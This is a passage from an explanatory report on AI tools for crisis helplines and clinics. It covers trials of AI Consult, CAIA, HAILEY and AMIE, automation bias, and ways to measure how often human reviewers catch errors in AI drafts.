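Timing mattered too. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. A helpline has even less room for delay, because a warning about a message is of little use once the counsellor has sent it.

Even a compulsory pop-up didn't make clinicians act. Korom and colleagues tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved. For comparison, Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Among clinicians with the tool, the share fell to about 20% only after Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, arranged coaching from colleagues, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. It stayed at about 40% in the other group.

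The coaching seems worth copying, but if I managed a clinic, I would be more careful with the ranking, because clinicians can improve their rank by following the software even when it is wrong.

CAIA, the German system for email counselling, updates most of its analysis automatically after each message from the client, but keeps it in folded panels beside the email until the counsellor opens one. *CAIA in Practice* describes a four-week evaluation in which 34 professional counsellors wrote to 13 trained students who played the clients. The counsellors mostly opened the panels in the order they appeared on the screen. Layout therefore has some influence on which advice people read, and a supplier would do well to put its most reliable function at the top.

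One of CAIA's functions does appear without a click. It writes a short subject line for a client's email and shows it next to the client's own, which is often just "Help" or "Problem". *From "Help" to Helpful* (Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) gives "Daughter hurts herself, worry and helplessness" as a good example and "Problem with Child" as a poor one. These subject lines belong in tier 3 because a counsellor with 30 unread emails may use them to decide which to open first.

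### What AI Consult did for patients

At Penda, the staff-facing tool AI Consult improved clinicians' work without clearly improving patient outcomes. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had independent physicians rate a sample of the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The physicians agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained an error.

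*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

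Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have prevented a fair number of failures or none. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes.

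The notes did improve. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The typical consultation took 11 minutes with or without it, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

Some patients probably benefited a great deal. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A few such cases could matter enormously to the families but be too rare to change the average result in a trial of this size.

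Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Clinicians seem to have passed up a lot of good advice. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why patients did no better.

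Following every alert wouldn't be safe either. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the encounters it examined, and some of them ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

### A full draft or something smaller

A complete draft gives a stuck counsellor the most immediate relief, but it also sets the reply's focus before the counsellor has chosen one. Pham and colleagues worry that asking counsellors to approve whole messages favours efficiency over engagement. They suggest offering separate pieces, such as an empathetic phrase or a safety flag, or limiting how often counsellors can request a draft in one conversation.

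One example is HAILEY, a research system for online peer support that suggests phrases to insert or replace after the peer supporter has written a reply. The supporter has already decided what to say and can judge a single phrase quickly. Steigerwald and colleagues report that in a randomised trial with 300 peer supporters from the TalkLife platform, HAILEY increased the empathy of their replies by 19.6%.

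The trial measured empathy in the writing, not whether readers felt better. It also involved peers rather than trained counsellors, and the Indian counsellors were deleting empathy from their drafts. A tool like HAILEY may well help people who find supportive language difficult but annoy people who already write it easily.

The Dutch suicide-prevention helpline 113 tested a recommender that found moments in earlier chats resembling the current one and showed them to counsellors to draw on while writing their own replies. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in a randomised trial, *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines*. Counsellors who had the tool reported no significant gain in confidence in their own work, and they often consulted it after they had already replied. As at Penda, poorly timed help can easily go unused. Pham and colleagues consider it unclear whether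 smaller suggestions like these can save as much time as full drafts.

CAIA advises counsellors on a case instead of drafting messages for them to send. Its most popular function, which suggests methods for the next reply, accounted for 190 of 1,128 recorded panel openings. The function that proposes hypotheses about a client's relationships came second with 178, even though counsellors left seven negative comments about it and only three positive ones. Some called the hypotheses superficial but kept reading them. A wrong hypothesis can still be useful if it makes a counsellor think about why it is wrong, which a wrong draft rarely does. The danger is that a tired counsellor accepts the hypothesis without questioning it.

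Counsellors were much less forgiving of factual errors. CAIA also draws a diagram of the people in a client's life, and 14 of the 15 comments on it were negative, partly because it gave people the wrong roles. Several of its other functions put a quotation mark beside each fact, which the counsellor can hover over to see the source passage. This simple feature is very good because counsellors can check a fact at a glance instead of searching through a long correspondence. It doesn't show what the software left out, though, and counsellors complained about omissions too.

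The helpline software Aselo uses AI to draft summaries of conversations. These are full drafts too, but they are much easier to supervise than replies because the counsellor has just had the conversation and nobody is waiting for an answer. There are also far fewer of them, with the example helpline producing 10,000 summaries a month and 200,000 replies. Checking each summary for a full minute would take 167 hours a month, less than a third of the time needed to check every reply for ten seconds.

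### What staff must do before a message goes out

Requiring counsellors to change every draft would lead to pointless edits and take a lot of time. If the requirement added five seconds to each message, counsellors at the example helpline would spend about 278 extra hours a month on it.

A small extra step may be more useful. Many of the Indian counsellors said they copied the draft and pasted it into the conversation, while others edited it inside the tool. A counsellor might notice a problem while copying, but could also paste the draft without reading it.

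A copilot might do better to leave out the part of a reply that needs the counsellor's judgement. The Indian counsellors deleted questions most often, so the copilot could draft the opening and leave any question to the counsellor. The counsellor would have less to delete, and would have to think about the conversation to finish the message. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would save less time than a complete draft when the AI's question was a good one.

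A service could also switch off full drafts once a user discloses a plan for suicide. In the example helpline, about 6,000 messages a month belong to conversations with imminent risk. If writing each one unaided took 30 seconds longer, counsellors would spend an extra 50 hours a month. That is manageable, but some of the Indian counsellors found the copilot most helpful in these conversations. A reasonable compromise is to remove the ready-made reply but keep a prompt that lists the safety questions the counsellor hasn't asked yet.

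### What to log

The ambiguity in the 70.5% figure shows why logging needs to be part of the design. For each draft, a copilot should record whether the counsellor discarded it, sent it unchanged or edited it, and how long it was on screen. The log should include discarded drafts, because they are the most likely to show what the AI gets wrong. It should also record which model version wrote each draft. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to a particular version, and NEDA's experience with Tessa shows how much a supplier's update can change a tool.

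Penda's silent mode is worth copying. A helpline could run a copilot for a month without showing anyone its drafts, then compare them with what counsellors wrote. The drafts would pose no risk to users, but the supplier would still process users' messages, so the same questions about consent and data apply.

Logs also monitor staff. Three of the 34 counsellors in the CAIA evaluation declined browser tracking. If managers use the records to discipline people, counsellors will learn to leave drafts on screen longer and change a word before sending. The log would then be little evidence of how carefully they review drafts. It would be safer to use individual records for coaching and totals for decisions about the tool.

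### Practising on simulated callers

Training simulators avoid most of these problems. The Trevor Project, a US suicide-prevention organisation for LGBTQ young people, introduced one in 2021. Trainees text with Riley, an invented teenager from North Carolina who feels anxious and depressed. The AI writes its own replies, as a chatbot would, but it plays the person who needs help, so a strange reply wastes only a few minutes of practice.

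Most of the evidence still concerns performance in training. Steigerwald and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which Patient-Ψ, a simulator for therapists, improved the accuracy of trainees' case assessments by 18%. A helpline could also let counsellors try a new copilot on simulated callers, so that nobody has to learn how it works during a real emergency.

### Choosing among the designs

| Design | What it buys | What it costs |
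|---|---|---|
| Full draft on request | Quick wording and less stress | The AI frames the reply, and the counsellor who has missed something may not ask |
| Suggested phrases | The counsellor decides what to say first | Less time saved, and perhaps too much stock empathy |
| Advice or hypotheses about a case | New ideas, some of them useful even when wrong | Reading time, and a risk of adopting a bad theory |
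| Past examples or reference material | Text from a source the counsellor can check | It may not fit, or may arrive too late |
| Automatic graded alerts | Help for staff who haven't noticed a problem | Constant tuning, coaching and some alert fatigue |
| Summaries | Less paperwork, with time to check it | A missed error stays in the file |

A helpline that is new to AI should probably start with summaries and reference material, which are easiest to check. Alerts about missed safety questions are a sensible next step if the service is able to tune them. Full drafts are harder to justify. Counsellors like them, and a helpline with a long queue has good reason to want them, but Pham and colleagues didn't measure whether users waited less or felt better. A service that adopts them anyway should start with a few experienced counsellors and ordinary conversations, and track how the drafts affect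 its users.

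## Testing whether the human check works

A service that gives AI drafts to a few experienced counsellors relies on them to stop the bad ones, and they won't stop them all. Human review is a safeguard with a failure rate, which a service can measure much as it would measure the failure rate of software. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct or reject, belongs in a short formula:

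**errors reaching users = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Earlier calculations for the example helpline assumed that one draft in 1,000 was seriously wrong. Suppose instead that 1% of the copilot's 200,000 monthly drafts are wrong, so counsellors face 2,000 wrong drafts a month. If they catch 60% of these, 800 reach users, compared with 200 if they catch 90%. An unreviewed tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time would also send users 200 wrong drafts.

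| Share of drafts that are wrong | No review | 35% caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,300 | 800 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 650 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 130 | 80 | 20 |

A single catch rate doesn't show which errors get through. Say 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong drafts contain obvious mistakes, such as the wrong name, and counsellors catch 75% of these. The other 500 miss a hint of suicide, and counsellors catch 15%. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but more than half of the 800 errors that reach users are missed hints of suicide. A service should work out a separate catch rate for its most serious errors. Counsellors also make mistakes when they write messages themselves, so 800 bad messages a month isn't necessarily 800 more than before.

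### Doctors who reviewed drafts with planted errors

The most direct evidence on how often reviewers catch AI errors comes from doctors answering pat
portal messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

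Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 physicians. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A service therefore can't find out whether its human check works by asking the reviewers.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. This is a problem for a helpline that treats edits as proof of careful review, because a counsellor can soften the greeting and miss the dangerous sentence below it.

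The physicians were answering fictitious patients, which may have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so they had more reason to stay suspicious than someone whose tool gets one draft in 100 wrong.

An older study gives some idea of the harm a missed error could do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists rated the drafts, and about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is long out of date, so that figure is not an estimate for current models. The effect on the physicians may still apply. Their replies became longer and more alike when they worked from drafts, which suggests that a draft shapes the reply even when the physician edits it.

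Clinicians seem much more sceptical in live use. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts at first, and only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. In another, physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages from 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians, who started from the draft in 58% of cases. They kept more than 10% of the draft's text in fewer than half of those cases. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports low use and a near-universal need for edits.

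These clinicians could ignore the draft and start from a blank reply, but a counsellor who has asked a copilot for help is probably more inclined to accept what it offers. The pilots also mostly measured how much clinicians edited, and the physicians in Biro's study showed that this can be quite different from how many errors they found.

### Automation bias

Doctors deferred to software long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which a program had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

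*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives more dramatic figures from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. There was no real AI, and few clinics would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a counsellor could come to trust a copilot in much the same way after a good first week.

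*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a psychologist follows bad advice from an AI, from errors of omission, in which a psychologist fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. Omissions may be the greater danger on a crisis line, because if a user hints at suicide and the AI's draft doesn't mention it, there is no false sentence for the counsellor to delete.

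Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got error-free recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

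NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some probably avoided the errors because they never read them. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that 46 physicians gave both unaided and with a language model's help. With help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse nearly five to one. But an AI can improve average accuracy even when its reviewers are poor at catching its mistakes. When a physician in the study was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted its advice only 64.6% of the time.

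*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassuring evidence from real clinics. To check whether physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments, researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though physicians could have followed an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the overall pattern. Few other results come from real consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks, where no physician had a suicidal person waiting for a reply.

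### Attention to rare errors

As software improves, reviewing its output gets duller. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Scult and colleagues draw on later research of this kind to argue against having clinicians approve every AI output, because even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Most of these researchers work for a company whose coaching chatbot replies without prior approval, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the problem was documented long before their product existed.

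Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, a counsellor has to read the user's messages and think about the conversation anyway, which should help her stay alert. Reviewing a long list of finished chatbot conversations is much more like watching Mackworth's clock.

Still, errors can become rare enough to be a problem for counsellors too. A counsellor who gets 160 drafts in a shift will see one or two wrong ones at an error rate of 1%, but only about one every six shifts at 0.1%. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians had become less vigilant after only 18 drafts because most of the drafts were fine.

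Better software can therefore help users less than the supplier's figures suggest. Suppose an update cuts the copilot's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but counsellors relax so much that their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. Users would still receive 800 wrong messages a month. The catch rate probably wouldn't fall that far, but a helpline won't know how far it has fallen unless it measures it again after the update.

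Workload also matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure moved participants' final judgements closer to the AI's suggestions. A catch rate measured during a quiet shift may therefore be far too optimistic for a busy one. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but may also lead them to ignore good advice.

### When the pair does worse than the better partner

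Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that, on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while pairs did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Working together improved on the human's results when the human was the stronger partner, but made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was stronger.

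A reviewer improves the results only if she can tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. If she can't, and she is less accurate than the AI, she will overrule some correct answers and approve some wrong ones.

Physicians have run into the same problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians improved with AI but still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

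Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI pairs usually beat humans working alone, which is the relevant comparison for a helpline that wants to add a copilot. The comparison with AI alone matters only if the helpline would let the AI reply by itself. Scores on written cases with known answers are a poor guide to how the AI would handle a frightened texter, so a helpline shouldn't conclude from them that it would do better without counsellors.

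The meta-analysis is more worrying for queue ordering because it is a decision task. Supervisors must be able to overrule the ranking, but doing so on instinct could make an accurate ranking worse. The helpline should log each override and check afterwards whether the people moved up were at greater risk.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the months after.

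The researchers attributed the fall to doctors having come to depend on the highlights. Critics replied that the study did not randomise patients, who may have differed between the two periods, and that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so fatigue could explain part of the fall. A few months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill developed over thousands of procedures. A change of habit seems at least as plausible, since a doctor who expects help may look less carefully when it isn't there. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for the patient being examined.

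On the Indian crisis line, Pham and colleagues found that 69.6% of the counsellors surveyed thought the copilot had improved their skills, but one interviewee feared being unprepared for a move to phone calls. A helpline can test how well counsellors work without the copilot by giving them a few simulated conversations before they start using it and every six months afterwards. The first test is especially important for new counsellors, because otherwise the helpline won't know what they could do without the copilot.

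### How to plant errors

A helpline can measure its own catch rate by repeating Biro's experiment with its own staff. It shouldn't plant errors in live conversations, because a single missed draft could harm a caller. Even if the software blocked the message before it was sent, the counsellor would have spent time on a test while someone in distress waited. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing message tools in an isolated environment away from patients. A helpline could do the same with a separate copy of its chat software and simulated callers.

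The test could go like this:

1. Senior counsellors write 50 wrong drafts, preferably copying mistakes the copilot has really made. These might include an invented clinic, a draft that agrees with a user who feels like a burden, and one that overlooks a goodbye. They also grade each error by how much harm it could do.
2. The helpline mixes the wrong drafts with sound ones. At one wrong draft in 20, counsellors have to review 1,000 drafts, or nearly three hours of checking at ten seconds each. At a more realistic one in 100, they have to review 5,000, which takes about 14 hours. The shorter test is cheaper, but it probably flatters the reviewers because errors turn up so often.
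3. Managers tell counsellors that tests will happen but not which conversations they are. They spread the tests over day and night shifts, and over the beginning and end of each shift, with one, two or three chats open.
4. Someone who doesn't know which shift a reply came from decides whether the counsellor caught the error. Only removing or correcting the error itself counts. The same person notes any sound drafts that the counsellor made worse.

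If counsellors catch 30 of the 50 errors, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors, chance strongly affects the result. A simple way to estimate a 95% interval is to add two catches and two misses, which gives 32 out of 54, or 59.3%. The standard error is √(0.593 × 0.407 ÷ 54), or about 6.7 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 59.3%, from about 46% to 72%. At the example helpline, between 560 and 1,080 wrong drafts would therefore reach users each month.

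The helpline would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points either side. This assumes the results are independent. If five counsellors review ten errors each, one careless person affects a fifth of the results, and the true uncertainty is greater.

Comparing shifts takes even more data. If day staff catch 18 of 25 errors and night staff catch 12 of 25, the gap is 24 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 50 points, so there may be no difference at all. The helpline would need roughly 90 errors per shift to have a good chance of detecting a difference between catching 70% and catching 50%. A small service could pool its results over a year or share a set of tests with other helplines.

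The formula also needs the copilot's error rate. Experts can estimate it by reading a random sample of drafts, including the ones counsellors discarded. If ten out of 1,000 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the error rate and the catch rate are both at the favourable ends of their intervals, about 300 wrong messages reach users each month. If both are at the unfavourable ends, nearly 2,000 do. This range is uncomfortably wide, but it is narrower than a helpline could estimate without running the test.

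Between tests, managers can track unedited sends and review time by shift and workload. The planted errors can show how well these figures predict missed errors. A 40-word draft takes about ten seconds to read. Suppose counsellors catch 70% of planted errors when they spend at least ten seconds on a draft, and 20% when they spend less than three. Managers would then have good reason to step in on a night when half the drafts go out within three seconds. If the catch rate is the same at every speed, managers can learn little from review time and need not worry about it.

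### Remedies and their evidence

One of the better-tested remedies is to tell reviewers how far to trust each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembles that of the Pakistan trial, but here every physician faced the errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

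The physicians saw both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The traffic light also works only if the models behind it detect the error. If all three miss a farewell in an unfamiliar idiom, the counsellor sees a green light on the draft that most needs her attention.

It is less certain that explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomised 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The researchers credit it with helping radiologists find the model's errors, but their figures don't really support that. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time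 with little or no explanation. More of the gain probably came from the model being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists following its correct answers.

The third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did much worse. Radiologists adopted the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In its older guidance, the FDA favoured software that offered several options over software that gave one, but a list evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the alternatives.

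Links to sources can backfire too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, and 35% of the time when it did. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so the most persuasive errors may also have seemed the best supported. The link in a tier 2 reference tool is a safeguard only if the counsellor opens it and reads the source critically. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise, which reconciles some of these results. A highlighted sentence from the user's own email is easier to check than a long argument about the user's state of mind.

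Several other remedies have some support, mostly from outside counselling:

- **Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. A counsellor could record her own view of the suicide risk before the copilot shows its draft. It costs a few seconds, which is acceptable once or twice in a conversation but not for every message.
- **Making corrections easy.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort. A counsellor should be able to edit a draft where it appears, without opening another window or giving a reason.
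- **Shorter review periods and fewer open chats.** The vigilance research and the pathology experiment both point this way, but neither tested counsellors. A helpline could plant the same errors with one chat open and with three, and set its limit accordingly.
- **Training.** The 20-hour course in Pakistan didn't prevent harm from bad advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Practice with planted errors, followed by an explanation of each miss, is closer to the actual job and seems more promising, but it needs testing.

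A helpline can also reduce the number of outputs that need review. If counsellors requested drafts for only a quarter of their messages, the copilot would produce 50,000 a month. At a 1% error rate and a 60% catch rate, 200 wrong drafts would reach users, the same as if counsellors reviewed all 200,000 drafts and caught 90% of the errors. The helpline would give up much of the time it hoped to save, but it wouldn't have to raise its counsellors' catch rate from 60% to 90%.

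## Placing a human behind AI that talks to users

A chatbot's message usually reaches the user before any human sees it, so even a reviewer who catches every error can only limit the harm. How much she can limit it depends on how soon she sees a harmful message after the user receives it.

During a 15-minute delay, a user who receives one message a minute could read 15 more messages, some of which may build on the original mistake. A service can shorten the delay by having people watch more closely, or make it matter less by restricting what the AI may write. Existing systems range from scripts that staff can approve word by word to chatbots whose conversations mostly go unread.

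### Scripts that hand over to a person

Aselo's survey bot adds no delay, because staff can read its fixed script before launch. eMHIC calls this a safe way to let AI deal with users directly, provided the bot can fall back on a person.

Checking a script in advance mostly ensures that its wording is safe, but a harmless message can still do harm in the wrong place. Suppose a script has ten questions, each with two possible follow-ups. Staff can read the 30 messages in a few minutes, but a user can take 1,024 routes through them. If someone answers a question about their age with "I've taken all my tablets", a simple bot may thank them and ask where they live, missing a possible overdose.

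Aselo's bot passes people to a counsellor if they have trouble using it. This fallback isn't enough, because someone who has taken an overdose may have no trouble with the bot's survey. The bot should also transfer people to a counsellor when an answer suggests danger, and users should be able to ask for a human at any point.

### Company in the queue

Whakarongorau runs telehealth services in New Zealand and handles more than 7,000 contacts a day. In April 2026 it announced Welcome, an AI service it planned to launch in May. Welcome is for people waiting to text 1737, the national mental health helpline, or to use the webchat of Women's Refuge, which helps people facing family violence. McBeth (2026) reports in *Whakarongorau builds AI-powered Welcome service* that contacts from people at risk of harming themselves or others had nearly doubled in five years, and that these conversations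 now take about 50% longer.

Welcome starts by telling people that it is AI. They can then choose to wait in silence instead of chatting, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. If they chat, it asks for their contact details and why they got in touch, checks how they are doing and reflects back what they have written. It can offer breathing exercises or other non-clinical support if they agree, but it is not allowed to give clinical guidance or medical advice. The counsellor then starts the conversation with this background, according to *Whakarongorau Aotearoa / New Zealand Telehealth Services launches AI welcome service*, an announcement from Microsoft, which supplies the technology.

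Letting people wait without chatting to the AI gives them a real choice, as long as those who decline reach a counsellor just as soon. If counsellors started picking people whose problems they already knew about from the chat, those who declined would wait longer without realising it.

Reflecting back what someone has written is probably the riskiest thing Welcome may do. A breathing exercise is much the same for everyone, but a reflection has to fit the person, which gives a sycophantic AI more room to do harm. Asking for contact details also needs care on the Women's Refuge webchat. An abusive partner may be able to see the screen, so it would be sensible to ask first whether it is safe to chat.

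A bad message from Welcome could go uncorrected until the counsellor arrives. Texters to 988 have sometimes waited 12 minutes, which is long enough for an AI to send a dozen messages. The counsellor will notice the bad one only if they read the exchange. A summary of what the user said would leave out the AI's messages, so the counsellor's screen should show both sides of the exchange.

Louise Cowpertwait, a psychologist, told RNZ that having something to do while waiting can be really important for someone in distress, but that AI calls for caution when people are at their most vulnerable. Anna Campbell, who runs support services at Whakarongorau, told McBeth that success would be about connection, not efficiency. Connection is a reasonable aim but hard to measure. A useful test would be to offer Welcome to a random half of the people waiting and compare how many in each half are still there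 when a counsellor becomes free.

### Holding back the advice

Google's research chatbot AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. This version may take a patient's history but may not offer a diagnosis or give advice tailored to that patient. A physician decides on the advice later.

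One program interviews the patient. It collects the history, asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, then summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections. A separate program checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. After the interview, the system writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees the transcript, note and draft side by side, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

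Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison with the AI, they also consulted early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all of whom had to hold back advice as the AI did. Experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had done the interview.

The AI gave no individual advice in 90% of its consultations, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 72% for the physicians. It also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important. The reviewing physicians accepted its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

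Much of this is encouraging, but the physicians' sign-off improved the AI's work less than one might expect. In 93% of scenarios the physicians' edits didn't improve the AI's diagnoses, and in 22% they made them worse. Independent raters judged the physician's final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the physicians and the raters had different purposes in mind for the notes, which may partly explain these results. Physicians also found reviewing hard work, partly because the AI's notes were long.

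A physician has a chance to stop harmful advice in the final message before it reaches the patient, but a harmful remark during the interview goes uncorrected until the physician opens the case, which could be the next day. In a service with 1,000 such interviews a month, about 100 would contain something that a rater considered individual advice. None of the lapses in the study was definite, and a typical one was a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

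Withholding advice suits a clinic's first assessment better than it suits counselling, where a kind reply is part of the help. Even in an assessment, a patient who mentions suicide can't wait until morning for someone to open the file. The reviewing physicians complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact patients directly or escalate their care.

### Doctors who watch or follow closely behind

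Google and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 people chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could suggest possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat on a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if anyone seemed to be in danger, the AI badly upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

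The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats and commented on three. In one of these, AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, or 300 conversations a month at the example helpline.

The researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints because they hadn't tested AMIE on them. One such patient started a chat anyway because the recorded reason for the appointment wasn't what the patient wanted to discuss. A helpline should expect this to happen far more often.

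Having a physician watch live reduces the delay to seconds, but it takes one physician per conversation, who could talk to the patient directly instead. Live monitoring therefore makes most sense in a trial. Checks that staff fit around other work are less dependable. The clinic also sent each transcript and summary to the clinician due to see the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either.

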